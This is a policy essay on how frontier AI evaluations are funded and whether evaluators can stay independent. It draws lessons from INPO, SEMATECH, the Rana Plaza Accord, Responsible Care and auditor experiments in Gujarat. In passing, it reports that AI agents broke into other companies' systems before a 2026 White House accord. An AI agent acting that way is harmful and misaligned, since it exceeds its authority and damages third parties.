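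Accenture has a commercial reason to invest its own $1 billion. Its agreement with Anthropic is not exclusive, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, and Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers. If it develops a test for Anthropic and reuses it on another client's model, both clients' fees help pay for the test. A consulting firm can thus spread the cost of test methods across several frontier companies without getting them to agree on how much each should contribute. It would also have reason to keep its best methods secret.

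Accenture is Anthropic's business partner as well as its evaluator. The two had already agreed to co-invest in a centre inside Accenture that designs products based on Anthropic's Claude models, according to an earlier Anthropic announcement. They therefore have financial ties unrelated to safety, which complicates any claim that Accenture is independent.

Anthropic treats direct payment as a stopgap. It cited the "importance and urgency of this work" to justify paying directly, The Straits Times reported, and it plans to try other evaluators under different funding arrangements. One of them, METR, would pay for its part of the work from its own funds.

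### OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX

OpenAI has not paid all the outside assessors it has used. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK government institutes as assessors. METR takes no money from AI companies, and the institutes have public budgets. OpenAI also asks outsiders to review how it assesses risk, and has specialists try its models on real tasks from their own fields.

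Kalkar and colleagues nevertheless cite OpenAI as an example of a company that commissions and pays for evaluations. The amount it pays does not seem to be public. Like Anthropic, OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embedding evaluators, but it has not pledged a comparable sum for this.

Google, Meta and SpaceX do not seem to have announced any amount. Google and Meta have contributed in kind. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, they gave METR access to their internal models for its joint report and supplied it with free tokens. Amazon has also worked with METR on a pilot assessment. METR calls the free tokens "significant" and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so some of this contribution supports work that benefits everyone. But tokens probably cost a company much less to produce than it charges customers for them, and it can stop supplying them at any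 time.

Support in principle is much wider than the known spending. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluators, welcomes calls for embedded evaluation and links to posts by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceX. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that Google went further in June 2026 and called for audits of frontier models under government oversight. Such a call may be sincere, but it doesn't require the company to spend anything until a law passes.

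### METR's donors

METR, which evaluates more frontier companies than anyone else outside government, or at least publishes more about it, relies on donations. In 2024 it received about $17 million of a $38 million grant that it shared with RAND, a research institute. The grant came through the Audacious Project, which brings large donors together to fund ambitious charitable work (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months (METR, *Updates*).

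METR alone has thus raised about six times as much in half a year as the AI Safety Fund has had in total. Business Standard reports that METR has around 35 staff. If METR paid them all its top advertised salary, wages would come to $17.6 million a year, and $71 million would cover them for four years. This supports the chief executive's claim that METR has enough money but too few people.

METR's donors include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the UK government's AI Security Institute and several funds that pool donations. The Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, support both METR and the AI Safety Fund. METR cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies.

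Some critics think this rule keeps out less industry money than it appears to. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces links between evaluators, the charities that fund them and billionaires who have invested in AI companies. He asks whether putting a charity between an investor and an evaluator removes the investor's influence, and whether the public can be expected to trust the result. His chart of these links does not show that they changed any finding.

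An investor with shares in several AI companies loses money if an accident at one of them damages the rest, and so has a stronger financial reason than any single company to pay for evaluation of all of them. Donations from such investors would be an indirect way for the industry to fund a good it shares, although the donors may be thinking about the public rather than their shares.

### Government testers

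Governments also provide testing that companies don't pay for. Britain began building its evaluation team in November 2023, and the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the team as one of the largest in the world. The European AI Office pays METR for technical advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, but these payments are only a small part of METR's income.

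A draft US bill from June 2026 would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That is more than 30 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue. The newsletter doubted that the bill would pass.

### Who is behind the published tests

Many funding amounts are private, so dollar totals are incomplete. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper, counts evaluations instead. It starts from 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. For each evaluation in the cards, it identifies which organisation carried it out and who funded that organisation.

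This produced 519 evaluations, of which 68% were internal. The other 166 or so average just over two per system card. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some developers fund evaluators that help assess their models. Much of the funding comes from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The paper finds that this concentration is significantly higher than it would be if funding were spread at random.

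The count treats a short automated test and three weeks of work inside a company as one evaluation each, so the 68% figure does not measure the companies' share of the effort or spending. The count also depends on what companies choose to put in their system cards and which funders evaluators choose to disclose. It would miss an outside evaluation that a company commissioned and kept private. The direction of the error is therefore unclear, but the main finding would be wrong only if the companies had kept a great many outside evaluations private.

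The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the case when it says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. Donors pay METR, and taxpayers pay the government institutes. But a company still decides whether to give METR access, so the claim is closer to the truth about access than about money.

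### The White House Accord

The companies' most recent joint step, which involved no joint money, was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support for it.

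The accord is a page long and asks each company for four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine lists:

1. Technical controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
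4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no penalties and at first had no dates. Trump called it "morally binding".

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates, which followed on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

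The auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against, which is an odd order. Those standards are also internal, so each company could be audited against a different one, in which case customers could not use the results to compare Google with OpenAI. The regular meetings may eventually produce a common standard. The plan does not include a common fund, though it does not prevent two companies from hiring the same auditor.

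Microsoft and Amazon were the most notable companies that did not sign the accord. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. The chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir also had executives at the White House who did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. Their reasons are not public. Nadella had welcomed embedded evaluators earlier in September but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

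These absences mean that each joint effort has had a different membership:

| Company | Named donor to the AI Safety Fund | Member of the Frontier Model Forum | Signed the accord | Worked with METR on a risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Not listed |
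| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | Not listed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX | No | No | Yes | Not listed |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have taken part in all of these efforts, and the same three companies are planning a standards body together. Anyone designing a pooled fund could probably count on these three to join, but would have to persuade the others.

### What could explain the pattern

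Anthropic has announced far more money than anyone else, but it is mainly paying for evaluation of itself. It therefore only partly resembles the large member of Olson's privileged group, which values a shared good enough to pay for it alone while others use it for free. Its request for pooled funding fits that role, since a company paying for everything would want others to contribute. Its rivals may also benefit from the evaluators that Accenture trains and any methods that Accenture publishes, but they cannot use the reports on Claude in place of evaluations of their own models. They have not left Anthropic to pay alone, either. OpenAI promised embedded evaluators in the same month, and the other signatories have all agreed to hire auditors.

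The AI Safety Fund is a better place to look for a privileged group because its tests are shared. The companies have not published their individual contributions, so one company might have paid for nearly everything, or all four might have given the same amount.

The fund offers some evidence of free riding. Amazon and Meta can benefit from tests that other companies helped to pay for, and neither is a named donor. But both joined the Forum after the fund had started, and perhaps nobody asked them to contribute, so the list of donors alone can't show whether they are free riding.

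Reputation explains more of the record. Companies spend the most where they can put their own name on the result, and the least where the benefit goes to the whole industry. A bank choosing between two models may care that outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, but it is unlikely to care who paid to develop a virology test. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have been good at turning even somewhat alarming test results to their own advantage by choosing who gets access and what to feature in system cards.

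However, a company that sincerely feared its own models would behave in much the same way. It would start with the models it controls, and it would pay directly because setting up a fund takes time, which is the reason Anthropic gives. The two motives should lead to different behavior when an evaluator finds something embarrassing, because a company that mainly wanted a better reputation would try to keep the finding quiet. Embedded evaluation is too recent to have produced many such cases.

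Philanthropy may have crowded out some company funding. Frontier companies get METR's work in return for some tokens and staff time, and METR would pay for its own part in Anthropic's embedded evaluation. Epoch AI, a research institute that also works with industry, charges partners at least what consultants would, to avoid accidentally subsidising them.

But donations cannot have displaced company spending dollar for dollar. Anthropic announced its billion a month after METR announced its $71 million, and full crowding out would have led Anthropic to announce less. METR also refuses company money, so companies could not pay it even if they wanted to. Partial crowding out is still possible, because nobody knows what the companies would have spent if METR had never found donors. The case for it is strongest for shared test methods, where philanthropic money has been plentiful and company money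 has stayed flat.

Fear of rivals is a weaker explanation than one might expect. Four competitors gave METR access to their most capable internal models in the same month, and Anthropic chose an evaluator that intends to work for other developers. Companies that accept a shared evaluator should find it easier to accept a shared fund, which reveals nothing about their models. Rivalry may still explain why each company wants to choose its own auditor and negotiate the terms. If several of the six companies appoint the same firm by the 31 December deadline, leaks are evidently not their main worry.

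There is probably no fund for embedded evaluators because the plan to use them is so new. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding them only in September 2026, and Anthropic admits that many details are still open. The companies' earlier fund had a simpler task, but it took about six months to start its first round of grants, and the second round followed more than a year and a half later. A fund for embedded evaluation was therefore very unlikely to be ready by December.

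The companies have not topped up the AI Safety Fund and seem content to let it run down, even though it helped to produce a test that evaluators and governments use. In the three years since the fund began, the companies have become much richer and their models much more dangerous. Novelty does not explain the lack of new money, because if the companies had only needed time to get used to pooled funding, they should have added more by now.

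Political pressure, which this list of explanations omits, fits the timing of the joint efforts rather well. The Forum's members presented the AI Safety Fund as an important part of meeting commitments they had made at the White House earlier in 2023. The 2026 accord was signed in the White House after a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Kalkar and colleagues likewise describe the promises to embed evaluators as a response to public and political pressure. Each time, the companies did roughly what was needed to relieve the pressure, which was to set up a modest research fund in 2023 and to accept auditors in 2026. Nobody with power over the companies has yet insisted that they pool the money.

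A company that is waiting for others to pay and one that sees little value in shared methods both give little and say encouraging things, so this evidence doesn't distinguish them. A foundation could learn something about a company's reasons by offering to match the companies' contributions to a common fund, because an indifferent company would ignore the offer.

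## When other industries have paid for shared oversight voluntarily

Rival companies in several other industries have paid for shared oversight though no law required it, in one case for more than 45 years. They have also pooled far more money than the frontier AI companies have. But an industry can pay for a programme that does little for safety, as chemical producers appear to have done in the 1990s.

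### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

A reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict regulation but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects their plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO in detail as a possible model for the oil industry.

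The political scientist Joseph Rees told the early history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Officials told Rees that before the Three Mile Island accident, each utility behaved like an island or a barony. Afterwards, the utilities realised that another accident at the worst-run plant could close all the others.

Every company licensed to build or operate a commercial reactor in the United States has been a member of INPO ever since, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO wrote a chapter of that report. It now has 22 members, and its board consists of its chief executive and the chief executives of member companies.

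INPO bases dues on how many plant sites and reactors each member has. A utility can't lower its bill by claiming to care less about safety, because anyone can count its reactors. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, slightly under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors then operating. Contributions have been between $102 million and $113 million every year since 2013, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations*.

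The 2024 contributions of $112.3 million average $5.1 million per member, though some of the money may have come from suppliers or foreign operators. If six AI companies each paid that much, they would raise about $31 million a year, more than twice what the AI Safety Fund has had in total.

#### Inspections and grades

INPO inspects each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They spend two weeks analysing the plant's data, two weeks at the site and up to two more on the report. They look at maintenance, training and workers' exposure to radiation, and watch the operators deal with simulated problems.

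The inspectors that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) borrows from nuclear plant operators know the work and take ideas back to their employers. INPO also matches the industry's salaries, so it has largely avoided the shortage of expertise that hampers many government inspectorates.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and shows them the grades for every site. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 triggers a shutdown. When the oil spill commission described these meetings, about 40% of sites had a 1, 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all conference guests, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a 1.

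Embarrassment in front of peers hurts only the executive concerned, as the punishment in Fehr and Gächter's experiment did. The other executives also have a reason to help a struggling plant, and sometimes lend it their own staff.

#### The insurer and the regulator

The utilities insure their plants against damage through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sees INPO's ratings and charges less for plants with good ones. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight. No utility has tried this, and the insurer's board would probably consider dropping one that left. INPO can't exclude a utility from the benefits of a safer industry, but a utility that leaves INPO could lose its insurance.

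INPO can also suspend a member that ignores it. According to its 2007 *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO had never needed to do so.

Peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep at work. INPO scheduled more inspections, met the managers and wrote to them, but was not satisfied with their response. The plant closed only when the NRC, a government agency, ordered it to, more than two years after the first warning. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. Other utilities concluded that INPO had real power.

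INPO keeps its reports on individual plants from the public. But if a member breaks federal rules and fails to report it, INPO has to make sure the NRC finds out. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

#### Whether INPO made plants safer

In the early 1980s, a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. INPO reports that radiation doses and industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven.

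INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can tell how much. Every operator belongs to it, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. Ownership also changed, and the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation had raised the output of the affected reactors by about 10%. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

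INPO has also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture, and in 2005 it made safety culture the foundation of its inspection criteria.

Nuclear plants have an unusually strong financial incentive to be safe. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Place told Camacho (2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Avoiding one shutdown would therefore save enough to cover a reactor's dues for most of a decade. An AI company that finds a dangerous capability before release may avoid a disaster, but it also faces a delay that its rivals don't.

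INPO is now having trouble attracting newcomers. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors takes part in INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee small reactors.

The NRC plans fewer inspections, which its chair, Ho Nieh, defends by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh was on loan to INPO when the president nominated him to the NRC in 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. The NRC is therefore relying more on INPO just as new companies hesitate to join, and those companies have less reason to join when the NRC demands less of them.

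### Chipmakers and SEMATECH

Fourteen American chipmakers founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve their manufacturing technology, because they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. Each paid 1% of its chip sales a year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The federal government added about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. SEMATECH funded research and did not inspect anyone, so it is mainly useful as an example of how competing firms can set dues for a shared body.

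The limits favoured large companies. A company with $3 billion in sales paid $15 million, or 0.5%, while one with $20 million in sales would have had to pay 5%. Many small chipmakers stayed out. Three of the founders, LSI Logic, Micron and Harris, had left by 1994. Some of the companies that left objected that SEMATECH had moved from joint work on production methods to supporting equipment suppliers, whose machines outsiders could eventually buy too.

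In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared the research spending of SEMATECH's members with that of other American chipmakers. Members should have spent more in total if SEMATECH mainly committed them to research that benefits the whole industry, and less if it mainly saved them from duplicating each other's work. Irwin and Klenow estimated that members spent about $300 million a year, or around 9%, less than they otherwise would have. The members had not joined at random, so other differences between the companies may explain part of the reduction.

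A shared evaluation body could also reduce total spending. If five companies replace their separate virology tests with a shared one, they should spend less in total without any loss of safety. A fund should therefore not promise that its members will spend more on evaluation overall, and critics should not treat a fall in spending as proof of free riding.

Irwin and Klenow's result also weakens the case for a permanent subsidy, because companies that save money by sharing research have a reason to pay for it themselves. SEMATECH's federal funding ended after 1996, and its members carried on without it. Public money may still have helped SEMATECH start, before anyone knew what it would be worth.

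### Clothing brands after Rana Plaza

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed an agreement to inspect the factories that supplied the brands. More than 200 companies eventually joined. The International Accord has carried on the agreement since 2021 and extended it to Pakistan.

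Each brand paid for the inspections according to how much clothing it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. Engineers inspected each factory and published their findings. The factories had to make the repairs, and the brands had to make sure the factories could afford them. If a factory refused, every signatory had to stop buying from it.

Olson would have expected a group of 200 companies to fail without compulsion, so it matters that the brands bound themselves by signing a contract. A union that thought a brand was breaking the agreement could complain to a committee with equal numbers of union and brand representatives, and then go to binding arbitration. The unions brought two arbitration cases in 2016. Both ended in settlements, and one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million.

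Companies that pay into a fund may tolerate each other's lapses, since each may want the same tolerance later. The unions had no such reason to overlook lapses, which made the threat of arbitration believable. Walmart, Gap and other North American retailers set up a separate inspection programme instead of joining the Accord, partly because they feared being sued under it.

When a local organisation took over the inspections in Bangladesh in 2020, factories had fixed more than 90% of the hazards engineers had initially found, by the Accord's own count. No one knows how many they would have fixed without the Accord. The government and the retailers' programme were also inspecting factories, and many buyers would have asked about safety after Rana Plaza even without an agreement. Still, completed repairs are a more direct measure of safety than companies' promises to take it seriously.

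### Vehicle makers and boiler owners

The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies how air pollution harms people. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pays about half of its core budget, and vehicle and engine makers pay the other half. The makers faced emission rules whether or not they paid, and each side would have distrusted research that the other had commissioned alone. Joint funding produced evidence that both sides would find hard to dismiss.

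The institute's best-known test came when industry groups challenged two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute had other scientists reanalyse the data, and in 2000 it reported that the main findings held up. Many of its sponsors kept funding the institute even though the result was unwelcome to them. But the institute studies pollution in general and does not grade its sponsors' vehicles, so a bad result does not embarrass any particular company.

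After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure their boilers, according to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. It grew into the first TÜV, one of a group of inspection organisations that now test products ranging from cars to medical devices. In the early 1870s, the authorities began to exempt boilers from state inspection if such an association inspected them, so an owner who refused to pay an association would face a government inspector instead.

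### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The proportion of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much a company had to reduce its pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

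In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked. They used the EPA's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions. The data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox measured each company's performance as follows:

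1. They weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit.
3. They subtracted this estimate from what the factory actually emitted. A positive result meant that the factory was dirtier than similar ones.
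4. They averaged the results for each company's factories, giving larger factories more weight, and tracked how the average changed from year to year.

Members improved more slowly than non-members by this measure. The difference was small, about 6% of a standard deviation a year, but statistically significant. It was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care made members improve faster, but only weak reason to think it slowed them down.

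A second comparison used total emissions. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the decade, so Responsible Care might have looked very successful from that total alone. The main evidence for INPO has the same limitation, because it compares the industry before and after without a group of non-members for comparison.

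Emissions are also only part of safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. Both results may be right, because an explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry's reputation, while most people never hear about routine emissions.

#### Why weak sanctions attract poor performers

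As an invented example, suppose membership of a safety programme costs $1 million a year. The reputation it brings is worth $2 million to a clean company and $5 million to a dirty one, which has more to fear from regulators and lawsuits. The clean company already meets the programme's standard, but the dirty one would have to spend $6 million to meet it.

If inspectors enforce the standard, the clean company gains $1 million by joining. The dirty company stays out, because it would pay $7 million to join and meet the standard, and membership is worth only $5 million to it. If nobody checks, the dirty company pays only the $1 million dues and gains $4 million, four times as much as the clean one. Once the public notices that dirty companies belong, membership may no longer be worth the dues to the clean company, which would then leave. Dirty members can also make less effort to improve after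 joining, because membership shields them from some of the pressure to do so.

King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care were dirtier than similar companies outside it, and tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. But many had presumably joined the trade association before the programme existed, so the programme can't have attracted them. Companies that joined later were also dirtier than non-members, but so were those that left. There was no sign that clean companies were leaving, and they may have stayed for the association's other services, such as lobbying.

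By 2002 the association had strengthened Responsible Care by replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a security programme that outsiders verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

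### Failures are harder to find

INPO, SEMATECH and the Accord lasted long enough to publish accounts and attract researchers. If companies met after an accident but couldn't agree on dues, they probably left no records to study. A list of what successful bodies have in common therefore can't show how often the same conditions failed to produce a lasting body.

The oil spill commission describes several documented failures of voluntary oversight. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission started a voluntary programme in which large investment banks assessed their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities that had opposed regulation of coal ash adopted a voluntary plan instead, and the EPA stepped back from regulating it. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion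 gallons of ash.

The oil industry is the most instructive example of a shared effort that started but didn't last, because its position resembled that of the nuclear utilities. The largest oil companies were few and very rich, and they needed the government's permission to drill offshore. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, they promised substantial money for research on cleaning up spills, but the commission found that these commitments "were soon forgotten as memories dimmed".

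After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the commission investigating it wanted a new safety institute kept separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's lobby group. Industry representatives had told the commission that API's safety standards were the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. The industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within API anyway. By contrast, within about three months of the disaster, four of the five major oil companies had committed $1 billion to a shared system for containing blown-out wells. They could sell outsiders access to that equipment, but anyone can benefit from better safety research without paying for it.

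### Conditions that recur

| Body | Companies | What prompted it | Who paid | What a non-payer risked | Who could enforce it | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | 22 today | Three Mile Island | Members, by sites and reactors | Its insurance | The insurer and the NRC | Large improvement, no comparison group |
| SEMATECH | 14 at the start | Japanese competition | Members, 1% of chip sales within limits, plus federal money | Early use of the research | Nobody, since members could leave | Less duplicated research |
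| The Accord | Over 200 | Rana Plaza | Brands, by volume bought, up to $500,000 | Goodwill of unions and campaigners | Unions, through arbitration | Over 90% of original hazards fixed |
| Health Effects Institute | Most vehicle makers | Emission rules | Half from makers, half from the EPA | Research that regulators trust | The EPA, as joint funder | Findings that went against sponsors |
| Responsible Care | About 130 in 1990 | Bhopal and public distrust | Members, through trade association dues | Membership of the association | Nobody outside the industry | Emissions improved no faster than outsiders' |

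The number of member companies explains little about which groups succeeded. The Accord held its 200 signatories to their promises better than the chemical association held its members, who numbered about 130, and SEMATECH lost three members despite having only 14. Cost was seldom the obstacle either, since the members of every group could afford the dues. The successful groups based dues on something easy to count, such as reactors, sales or purchases.

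Every case followed a disaster or a shared threat, but the oil industry's experience suggests that the fear wears off. The bodies that lasted gave members a continuing reason to pay, through cheaper insurance, useful research or the threat of arbitration. Where inspection was involved, success also required inspectors from outside the company and someone with the power to act on what they found. King's list of what effective programmes share is similar, and includes pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules.

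Regulation limited competition between the nuclear utilities when they founded INPO, which made it easier for them to cooperate. But INPO survived the later deregulation of electricity markets, so a shared body may withstand competition once its members depend on it. It also helped that the utilities used similar technology. ExxonMobil's chief executive told the oil spill commission that drilling companies kept moving to new places and technologies, which would make INPO's approach harder to copy in full.

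### How frontier AI compares

Frontier companies easily meet the conditions on size and money. They could also agree on a simple contribution rule based on revenue or computing power, though both are harder to measure than the number of reactors. An accident at one company would probably harm the others' reputations. Under the White House Accord, six companies have committed to using outside auditors, which Responsible Care did not require in its first decade.

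The break-ins by AI agents that preceded the accord have so far been a milder shock than Three Mile Island, because they did not threaten to close the AI industry as that accident threatened to close the nuclear industry. If the companies' willingness to cooperate peaked with the accord, they should agree on dues soon.

Rivalry between AI firms is a more serious difference. A third of an INPO team's members are on short loan from other utilities, but OpenAI is unlikely to let Google's engineers examine an unreleased model, so a shared body for AI would have to train more of its own staff. Its inspectors would also have to keep up with models that change every few months, whereas a reactor's design changes little between inspections.

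Frontier AI also lacks the outside power that backed INPO. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies. This is beginning to change. An Illinois law will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require assessments every six months. California's new law, however, creates an official status for evaluators but does not require developers to use them.

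Insurers can't yet use discounts to encourage safety in AI as they do for nuclear plants. Some have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to offer a discount for reducing it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI is harder to insure than cars because it could cause losses in many places at once, and that clear liability laws would have to come first.

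The companies could copy the Accord without waiting for a regulator or an insurer, by signing a contract that fixes each company's dues for five years and guarantees evaluators a minimum level of access. To make the contract enforceable, they could give the evaluators, or a group that represents the public, the right to take a company that breaks it to arbitration. The contract would cost little to draft, and outsiders would learn something from a company's refusal to sign.

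## Whether an evaluator can be independent of the companies that fund it

Even with a contract that guarantees its budget for five years, an evaluator may be afraid of offending the companies that fund it. Besides paying for an evaluation, a company can influence it by choosing the evaluator, controlling what the evaluator sees and controlling what the evaluator publishes. According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier companies largely control all four channels at present.

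| Channel | How a company could misuse it | Whether a pooled fund closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | Hire one known for lenient reports | Only if the fund assigns evaluators |
| Paying the evaluator | Drop the evaluator after a harsh report | Mostly, if members cannot cut the budget |
| Controlling access | Hold back records or allow too little time | No |
| Controlling publication | Remove or delay embarrassing findings | No |

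The company controls access and publication because it owns the model and the records. A fund can write rules about both into its members' contracts, but it could do that no matter how it raised its money.

Letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators can by itself seriously damage the evaluators' independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency would go to another.

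### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies can't choose their auditors or control the auditors' pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator.

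Under the scheme, the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than a proper audit usually cost to carry out. Auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements and inventing the results.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

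1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

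Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. Auditors had reported that 7% of airborne particle readings at those plants were over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

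Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new rules, this fell to about 5%. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with more honest ones.

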